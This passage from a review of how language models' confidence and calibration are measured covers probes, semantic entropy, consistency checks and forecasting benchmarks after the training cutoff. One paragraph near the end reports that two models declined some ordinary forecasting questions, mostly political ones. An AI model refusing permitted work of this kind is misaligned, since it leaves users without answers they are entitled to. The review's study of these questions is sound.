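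A single stated probability also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write first. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This is a good reason to average several runs. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search lowered its Brier score by 6.6%.

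### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. If its reply to a forecasting question must be "yes" or "no", those probabilities can serve as the forecast. Yuan and colleagues use this formula:

$$\hat p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to "yes" and 0.72 to "no", with the rest on other tokens, the forecast is $0.24/(0.24 + 0.72) = 25\%$. The model was first trained to make these numbers accurate. Without such training, a token probability describes what the model is likely to write, which may differ a lot from how likely the event is.

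For a longer answer, the standard method multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This tends to give longer answers lower scores, and it splits an answer's probability between different wordings, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that these products were too high on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token, and too low on summaries and requests to other software, which are longer.

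Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the length problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and reading the probability of the token "True". The reply is one token long whatever the length of the answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this method before the model answers, asking "Are you able to answer the question correctly?" and reading the probability of "Yes".

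Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, but not every commercial service provides them. They are also harder to interpret after a model has reasoned at length. Sarfati and colleagues compared a larger Eternis model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on 67% of questions, but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and kept it 72% of the time.

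### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently each time. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation by meaning rather than by wording. Suppose someone asks a model five times who runs the mining company:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa Quispe | Quispe |
| 2 | Ms Quispe | Quispe |
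| 3 | It is R. Quispe | Quispe |
| 4 | Luis Paredes | Paredes |
| 5 | Jorge Salas | Salas |

A language model does the grouping, by checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other. The groups hold 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the answers, and the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The value ranges from 0, when all five answers mean the same thing, to $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, when they all differ in meaning. Without the grouping step, this example would score 1.61, because no two answers have the same wording. A simpler measure, self-consistency, is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. A fuller version of semantic entropy weights the groups by token probabilities, but the counting version doesn't need access to those probabilities.

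This method requires five full answers and up to ten comparisons. For a forecasting agent that searches and reasons for several minutes, it costs about five times as much as a single answer. The extra answers don't always help much. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals of whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve maths problems. It used macro-F1, which averages a score for detecting solvable problems with one for detecting unsolvable problems, and is 1 for a perfect signal. Self-consistency scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76.

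For yes-or-no forecasts, the natural equivalent is the spread of the probabilities across repeated runs. If five runs give 10%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 85%, most of them must be far from the best forecast. But if all five give 30%, their agreement shows very little, because they may all be missing the same information. The runs come from one model with one set of training data, and they will probably find the same search results.

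In the mayoral election between Torres and Vega, for example, five runs without local news would all give about 50%, with almost no spread, even though the model has no information about who is ahead.

The Eternis results show the same problem on real questions. When the larger model's immediate answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from its list of plausible candidates, so asking again would rarely have produced it.

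Using different models might help, but they learn from similar text and search the same web. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, found that models disagreed more when an event was at least a week away than in the last days before it, but the Brier score of their average forecast barely changed. More disagreement therefore didn't mean a worse average forecast, though the earliest figures come from few questions.

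### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer will be right. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations $h_1,\dots,h_N$ from one layer, and average them over the tokens. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to the record of right and wrong answers:

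$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

The ACUTE protocol of Subramani and colleagues is a version of this that uses a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, instead of a weighted sum. They tested it on six models with a score called EURO, which measures how useful a confidence signal is for deciding which answers to trust. If $u$ is the confidence that a user requires before trusting an answer, then:

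$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

They average this over all values of $u$. A perfect signal scores 1. If half the answers are right, a signal that always gives 50% scores 0.75, although it is perfectly calibrated.

| Task | Raw token probability | Best recalibrated token probability | Best ACUTE classifier |
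|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Requests to other software | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The middle column comes from correcting the token probabilities against past results, which needs no activations. On all three tasks, this correction improved results more than adding activations then did, and on summaries adding activations made almost no further difference. But the classifier needs little data and compute. With Gemma 3 12B on the software task, a classifier trained on 25 examples beat the corrected probabilities with 1,000. In another test, the classifier took 0.00007 seconds to assess an answer that the model took 15.75 seconds to write. The main obstacle is that only the developer, or someone running an open model, can read the activations.

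Subramani and colleagues did not test forecasts, but Sarfati and colleagues did:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

They present the lower calibration error as the main result, but the comparison is a little unfair. The probe learned from thousands of settled questions, while nobody used those outcomes to correct the stated numbers. Anyone with the outcomes could replace a stated "75%" with 44%. The same team made such a correction on maths problems, for a model already trained to state its confidence well. The corrected confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an error of 0.125 against 0.143.

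AUROC is more informative, because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't change it. The probe didn't improve AUROC for the Eternis model, but it did for GLM-4.5-Air. After the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed a probability, the gain was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left a gain of 0.055, with an interval that just included zero.

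The probe also became less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error on the Eternis model rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on the Al Jazeera questions, though the error of the model's stated confidence was still higher, at 0.178.

Researchers disagree on how complex a probe should be. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted when they had only 600 training examples per domain. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B reasoned at length, a linear probe did much worse than a small neural network, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.76. Forecasting systems usually reason at length, so their builders should probably try both.

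### Ratings before an answer

It would save money to know that a question is hopeless before working on it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, borrowed the idea of a "feeling of knowing" from psychology, where it means a person's sense that they know an answer before they have recalled it. They gave nine models 100 problems in text, code and images. Each model first gave a gut-feeling score from 0 to 1 and a short reason, under instructions not to calculate anything. After solving the problem, it rated its confidence in the answer. These are the results for six of the models:

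| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving | Calibration error before solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The early rating was informative in most of these models but nearly useless in Gemma 4. With only 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the models' ranking isn't reliable. Most of the ratings were also far too high or too low to use as probabilities. The models did not reliably reason for longer when their ratings were low, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

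The confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave after solving problems varied much more between problems (a standard deviation of 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). The ratings can therefore help to pick out difficult questions, but they are a poor way to choose the best of several answers to the same question.

Yang and colleagues trained small models to make such judgements, which they call capability self-assessment. They had a model attempt each problem five times and used the results to label the problem solvable or not. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Before attempting a problem, the model had to choose between solving it and passing it to a stronger model. It received a reward of $+1$ if its choice matched the label and $-1$ if not.

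For Qwen3-4B, training raised macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.80 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science, without making the model worse at solving problems. But when the same model was instead trained simply to copy the labels, it kept only 13% of its maths performance.

The trained models might only have learned which problems are hard for models in general. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved the same coding problems. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the trained models' choices still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates. The reverse correlation, with OLMoE's success rate, was only 0.04 to 0.09. The self-assessments therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

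Neither study tested forecasts. The closest evidence is from Sarfati and colleagues, whose probe already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the smaller Eternis model had started reasoning. The larger model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (correlation 0.90), and answering immediately took 50 to 70 times less compute. A system could use this to sort questions with little compute. But the prompt already contained the news articles, so these signals were measured after the research had been done.

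Training self-assessment on forecasts would also be slower. A maths problem has a known answer, so checking five attempts gives a label within minutes. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 30% was a good probability.

### What training teaches the model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*.

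They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. But the trained signal reflected different things on different questions. Close to the training data, it followed the model's accuracy. Further away, it followed the consistency of the model's answers, defined as:

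$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01. A signal that follows consistency will be high here and miss the error. This happened often on medical questions. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, had high trained confidence on many questions it almost always got wrong.

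Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model uses its own state. They compare the signal that follows accuracy to third-person metacognition, like that of an observer who has watched the model do well on arithmetic and badly on law. Of the two signals, only consistency carried over to distant topics.

If this also holds for forecasts, a model trained to judge its forecasts on elections and interest rates would give a less useful confidence signal on a question about a Peruvian mine. The signal would mostly reflect how strongly the model favoured one answer. This is uncertain, because the study covers only factual questions that small models answered without reasoning.

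Since 2022, researchers have also begun to check whether such training damages a model's other abilities, and to test these signals on forecasts. Models now reason at length before answering, which the 2022 methods did not have to handle.

### Consistency checks

Forecasts have one advantage over most factual answers: they have to obey the rules of probability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing forecasters on this, and Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list. Some of the checks, applied to the mine, are:

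| Check | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The pit opens by June ($A$), or it doesn't | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase | The same event in different words ($A'$) | $P(A) = P(A')$ |
| Consequence | Opening by June ($A$) implies opening by December ($B$) | $P(A) \le P(B)$ |
| And/or | The pit opens ($A$); the company makes a profit ($B$) | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$ |

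Each check takes at least one extra forecast, but it can be run before the outcome is known. Even good systems fail these checks. For the GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested on ForecastBench, the squared error on the negation check averaged 0.047. This means the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically missed adding up to 100% by about 22 percentage points, for example 70% for the event and 52% for its opposite.

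If a model's forecasts fail a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong. Passing is very little evidence that the model has relevant information, because forecasts can be consistent without it. For example, a model passes the negation check if it gives 85% to the second pit opening and 15% to it not opening, but it also passes if it gives 50% to each.

Yuan and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent does little by itself to improve accuracy. They first moved each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set. If a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, this method changes both to 45%. If the best forecasts were 40% and 30%, the change makes the correct 40% forecast worse. The method removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking an untrained language model to reconcile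 the forecasts also removed every inconsistency, but made the score 4.0% worse.

They did better by training a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before adjusting them. This left some violations but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from pooling evidence. Paleka and colleagues found that consistency correlates with accuracy, so these checks are a reasonable way to compare forecasters before any outcomes are known. The checks are much less useful for telling whether a forecaster has any information about a particular mine.

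### Comparing the signals

People using a commercial model through its ordinary interface can ask for ratings, repeat the question and run consistency checks, but they can't train a probe. This may not matter much for forecasts, since the probe clearly helped sort right answers from wrong ones in only one of three models.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per question | Evidence on facts and problems | Evidence on future events |
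|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few tokens | Correlation with accuracy of 0.04 in ten small untrained models | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 on open-ended questions, but overconfident |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Macro-F1 of 0.76 on maths; often badly calibrated | Can serve as yes-or-no forecasts after training |
| Repeated answers | Any model | Five or more full answers | Macro-F1 of 0.75 to 0.78 on maths | Averaging ten runs lowers the Brier score by 6.6%; agreement can hide a shared gap |
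| Activation classifier | Internal activations and settled questions for training | Almost none once trained | EURO of 0.78 to 0.88, against 0.77 to 0.79 for corrected token probabilities | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78 on open-ended questions |
| Feeling-of-knowing rating | Any model | One short reply | AUROC of 0.53 to 0.82 in six models | Not tested by Cao and colleagues |
| Trained self-assessment | Ability to retrain the model | About 150 tokens once trained | Macro-F1 of 0.80 on maths | Not tested by Yang and colleagues |
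| Consistency checks | Any model | One or more extra forecasts | Designed for forecasts | Expose contradictions; removing them changed the Brier score by between −2.8% and +4.0% |

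## Testing confidence on events after the training cutoff

A model that is 95% confident in a right answer about history may be judging its own knowledge well, or the same question and answer may have appeared many times in its training data. A model cannot have memorised the outcomes of events after its training cutoff, so its confidence about them has to come from general knowledge or from news it has found since.

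Researchers use two designs. In a live test, they ask the model about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes, often for months. In a backtest, they choose a past date that falls after the model's cutoff, ask the model to forecast as if that were today, and score the answers immediately. Backtests are much faster, but they only work if the model has no access to anything published after the chosen date.

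### How later information leaks in

Date filters often fail to keep later information out of search results. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the filter's date, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo's filter were 81% and 55%. This happens partly because a web page can keep its original date when someone updates the text, and because an old article may show current headlines beside it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

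In the audit's forecasting experiment, the Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with badly leaking ones. Leakage is especially harmful to a test of metacognition because it supplies the information that the model is supposed to recognise it lacks. If a leaked page says that the second pit in Peru opened in May, the model will state 99%, and the tester will record a confident and accurate forecast on a question the model should have had no information about.

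Some defences are better than a date filter alone. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that also uses a language model to check the content of each result, puts date limits on the other tools, and blocks the sites that settle the questions. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) avoided live search. For their benchmark, BTF-2, they saved about 15 million web documents around the time they wrote the questions, and the forecasting agents can search only those.

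Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined an archive of old news with live search. A reviewing model checks the text of each live page, without access to the question or answer, and withholds any page with later information. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. In a second review of 3,087 pages, with more reasoning effort, it found later information in 14 that it had previously let through.

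Later information can also come from training, if the model's cutoff falls after the date of the backtest. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably tell when information became available (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). Liptay and colleagues noticed such leakage in Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff. On questions set in October 2025, it appeared to use knowledge from after that month.

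### Two reports of severe overconfidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, one of the most direct tests of confidence on events after the training cutoff. It has 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff among the five models tested. About 28% of the questions were on sport and 18% on politics, and 40% resolved yes. The models had no search tool.

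Accuracy was similar across the models, from 64% to 69%, but expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude did better than always forecasting the base rate of 40%, with a skill score of 0.057. GPT-5.2 did far worse, with a score of −0.799. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

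Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a study from the research group Lossfunk, asked how much the topic matters and whether news helps. They gave four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with 25 in each of six topics. The models answered once without any news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. Averaged over the four models, the share of right answers was:

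| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

News helped in finance and sports and hurt in entertainment and technology, but made almost no difference overall. With 25 questions in a topic, one question changes the score by four percentage points, so chance could explain several of these changes. The 85% for geopolitics may also be weak evidence of skill, because if most of those questions resolved no, a model could have scored as well by always answering no.

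Karkar and Chopra's more useful contribution is a description of three ways in which news misled the models.

Recency bias means giving too much weight to the latest headlines. Without news, a model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, since the index would have had to rise unusually fast. With snippets about the index returning to 6,000 and analysts raising their targets, the model gave 54%, but the index did not get there.

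Rumour overweighting means treating speculation as if it were policy. The question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model's probability rose from 12% to 42% after it read about recent tariff increases, although no further increase followed. (Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched its answer to yes, but in their log it stays at no.)

Definition drift means that the news changes what the model takes the question to be about. Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, the model at first correctly assumed that MATS was an academic programme and gave 58%. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model gave 35% because trade shows open registration months ahead. This failure is the most relevant to metacognition because the model wrote that the acronym was ambiguous but still based its forecast on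 the wrong meaning.

### Confidence in what?

Both studies probably overstate how badly calibrated some of the models were, because of the way they asked for confidence.

Nel asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". The prompt also included an instruction to be calibrated, so that when the model is 70% confident it is correct about 70% of the time. That instruction suggests a different number, the model's confidence in its own answer. The two numbers are the same if the model answers "yes", but they add up to 100 if it answers "no". Suppose a model puts the chance that the second pit will open by June at 5%. It should write "no, 5". If it gives its confidence in "no" instead, it will write "no, 95", and if the pit doesn't open, its squared error will be 0.9025 instead of 0.0025.

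GPT-5.2 seems to have made this mistake. It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%. Taken literally, those numbers put the chance of the other 230 events at 50% or higher.

Nel's tables also give conflicting figures for how often GPT-5.2 was right when it stated confidence above 90%. One table puts its accuracy at 33.7%, while another reports that 27.7% of such forecasts were wrong, so about 72% were right. The 33.7% is how often the event happened, which equals accuracy only if the model had answered "yes". Multiplying each "accuracy" in that table by the number of forecasts in its bin and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of questions that resolved yes, whereas GPT-5.2 gave 196 right answers.

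The average number in this group was 95.9%, about 62 percentage points above 33.7%. If GPT-5.2 was rating its own answers, the right comparison is with 72%, and the gap is about 24 points.

The other models apparently mixed the two meanings:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Reported calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported Brier score | Re-estimated Brier score |
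|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | about 120 | 0.297 | 16.0 points | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | about 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points | 0.433 | 0.25 |

Claude nearly always used the number as Nel intended and had by far the lowest reported calibration error. GPT-5.2 almost never used it that way and had the highest. Much of the reported difference between models therefore came from how they interpreted the prompt.

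The column for confidence minus accuracy mostly avoids the problem, because Nel's average confidence counts "no, 5" as 95% confidence in "no", the same as "no, 95". All five models were still overconfident on this measure. With 300 questions, accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so Claude's gap could be chance, but the other four gaps are too large for that. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were still wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

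The last column is a rough re-scoring from Nel's published averages. Let $c$ be a model's confidence in its answer, and let $r$ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is then:

$$\overline{(c-r)^2} = \overline{c^2} - 2\,\overline{c\,r} + \bar{r}$$

For GPT-5.2 this is about $0.66 - 2 \times 0.53 + 0.65 = 0.25$. Always stating the base rate scores 0.24. All five models scored close to that, and Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better, so the claim that four of the five did much worse than the base rate is wrong.

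There is also no good evidence here that reasoning harms calibration. That claim rested mainly on GPT-5.2's figure of 0.395, but the model's corrected gap is similar to Qwen's. A proper test would also compare the same model with more and less reasoning. The models' raw responses could confirm all this, but it's hard to think of another reason for 230 such contradictions.

Karkar and Chopra's prompt was vaguer. It asked for "YES/NO" and then "the confidence", while their Brier formula treats that number as the probability of yes. GPT-4.1's results on geopolitics show that something went wrong. It was right on 88% of the questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have had a squared error of at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score could not have exceeded:

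$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

The log of the S&P 500 question shows how this could happen. The model estimated a 34% chance of yes, answered "no", and gave 0.66 as its confidence in "no". But in the MATS example, the response gives 0.65 for "no" and the log records 0.35, so it may be that only some of the numbers were converted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 had Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.14 on geopolitics at nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the fault affected some models much more than others. The accuracy figures still stand because they don't depend on the confidence numbers, but the study's comparisons of calibration between models are not safe to use.

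An older benchmark has a related problem. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 settled questions from Metaculus, some of which ask for a date or a quantity rather than yes or no. They tested models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which are now of historical interest only. On yes-or-no questions, they compared each model's confidence with a target derived from the Metaculus crowd instead of with the outcome. If the crowd gave probability $P$ to the outcome that occurred, the target was:

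$$C = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln P - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}\right)$$

As in the formula for probes, $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Even if the crowd was certain and right ($P = 1$), the target is only $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so a model that was also certain and right would lose points. The benchmark's "Brier scores" of 0.32 to 0.82 therefore can't be compared with ordinary ones. Its results still show that accuracy can mislead. GPT-2 XL (2019) was right on 67% of yes-or-no questions and the much newer LLaMA-7B on 57%. This gap probably comes more from how often each model answered no than from foresight.

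### Asking for the probability of the event

Models appear better calibrated in studies that ask only for the probability of the event. The most favourable results come from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which presents Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi's markets. On 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, the five models highlighted in the paper had calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market price. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187.

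However, these models' prompts included recent news and the current market price, and on a sample of 100 events the price alone was almost as useful as both together. So a model could be well calibrated on an obscure question just by staying near the price. The models did more than copy the price, since they were better calibrated than the market, perhaps because they tended to give less extreme probabilities.

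The mix of questions may also have helped. Sport made up 76% of the events, and bettors on sport have long records to work from. The events contained 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 each, so many of the markets were probably long shots, for which a forecast near zero is nearly always well calibrated. Prophet Arena shows that models can state calibrated probabilities when they have good information, but it doesn't test whether they notice when they lack it.

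Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them news, market prices or search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that settled after 30 June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Their skill scores were roughly 0.11 to 0.15, which is a modest improvement but well above what Nel reported for most models under similar conditions.

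Li and colleagues' table lists training cutoffs after 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026. Those models could have learned the outcomes of some questions the paper calls "post-cutoff". Any such exposure probably didn't matter much, because Claude Opus 4.1, the one with an earlier cutoff, had the best score. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base rate.

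Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to fail on the same events. The correlation between models' squared errors averaged 0.62 on the later questions, compared with 0.42 on the earlier ones. This suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence that any of them has the relevant information.

BTF-2 lies between these extremes, because its agents can search a large archive but aren't given a market price in the prompt. It has 1,417 questions from October to December 2025, mostly on politics, policy and economics. Liptay and colleagues split each Brier score into its parts, including the squared calibration gap. The square root of that gap gives a typical miss in percentage points:

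| Agent | Brier score | Squared calibration gap | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | about 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | about 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | about 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | about 5 points |

The parts imply that always stating the base rate would score about 0.20, so all four agents did clearly better. Grok was the best calibrated but the least accurate, because its forecasts were the worst at separating events from non-events.

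Few results are available yet for models released since mid-2026. Wang and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. With search, the best agent's squared error was about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%, giving a Brier score of about 0.17. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents did as well as the market with search, but all eight did worse than the market without it.

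On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Some of this is unavoidable. A forecast does worse than 50% whenever it is on the wrong side of 50%, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 75% would be on the wrong side a quarter of the time. The overall figure doesn't show whether the agents could have known in advance which questions they would get wrong, so it can't establish that they failed to notice their ignorance.

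GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also declined some questions, mostly political ones. Because these refusals depend on the topic, they probably reflect the developer's policy more than gaps in the models' knowledge. Wang and colleagues score each model only on the questions it answered, so the refusals could slightly affect the comparison.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) evaluates four frontier models' forecasts and bets on all 104 matches. It separately scores calibration, betting decisions and self-knowledge (whether a model could identify when it had been wrong), and finds that the models differed in behaviour rather than accuracy.

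### Revising a forecast when news arrives

A forecaster that understands its own uncertainty should also know how much to change its forecast in response to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. Each model gave a probability before and after reading the news, and they checked whether the direction of the change (up, down or none) matched that of the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

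The models matched the crowd's direction only 21% to 35% of the time, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three directions at random. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched 49% of the time, so it could partly interpret the news but didn't adjust its probabilities accordingly. Giving the two larger models all the news so far, instead of just the latest item, reduced their agreement with the crowd.

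This may be another measurement error. The researchers describe the crowd's figure as the probability it gave the correct outcome, but they use the model's probability of yes. Suppose bad news about the second pit lowers the crowd's probability of an opening from 40% to 20%, and the pit doesn't open. The crowd's probability for the correct outcome has risen from 60% to 80%, so a model that also lowered its probability of an opening would count as moving the wrong way. If the calculation follows the description, this affects every question that resolved no.

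The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show small changes. They had at most 8 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence about current forecasters, but newer agents still have trouble weighing news. Wang and colleagues found agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The first error resembles the tendency to give rumours too much weight that Karkar and Chopra saw in much older models.

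### Asking what could be missing

Liptay and colleagues used BTF-2 to look for differences in how forecasters reason. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, and they compared their own best agent with three general ones on 1,367 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the written rationale for each forecast and ranked ten elements of good forecasting by how prominent they were. One element is the pre-mortem (grouped with the post-mortem), in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and asks why. The table gives the share of rationales in which an element ranked in the top three:

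| | FutureSearch's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem or post-mortem | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards (unlikely but decisive events) | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The most accurate agent wrote far more about how it might be wrong. In one example from *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026), it gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding bill, then listed specific ways the forecast could fail, starting with a shutdown that lasted until the end of the year. Schwarz sees such reasoning as a sign that the agent is aware of "unknown unknowns", but adds that nobody knows whether it causes the better forecasts.

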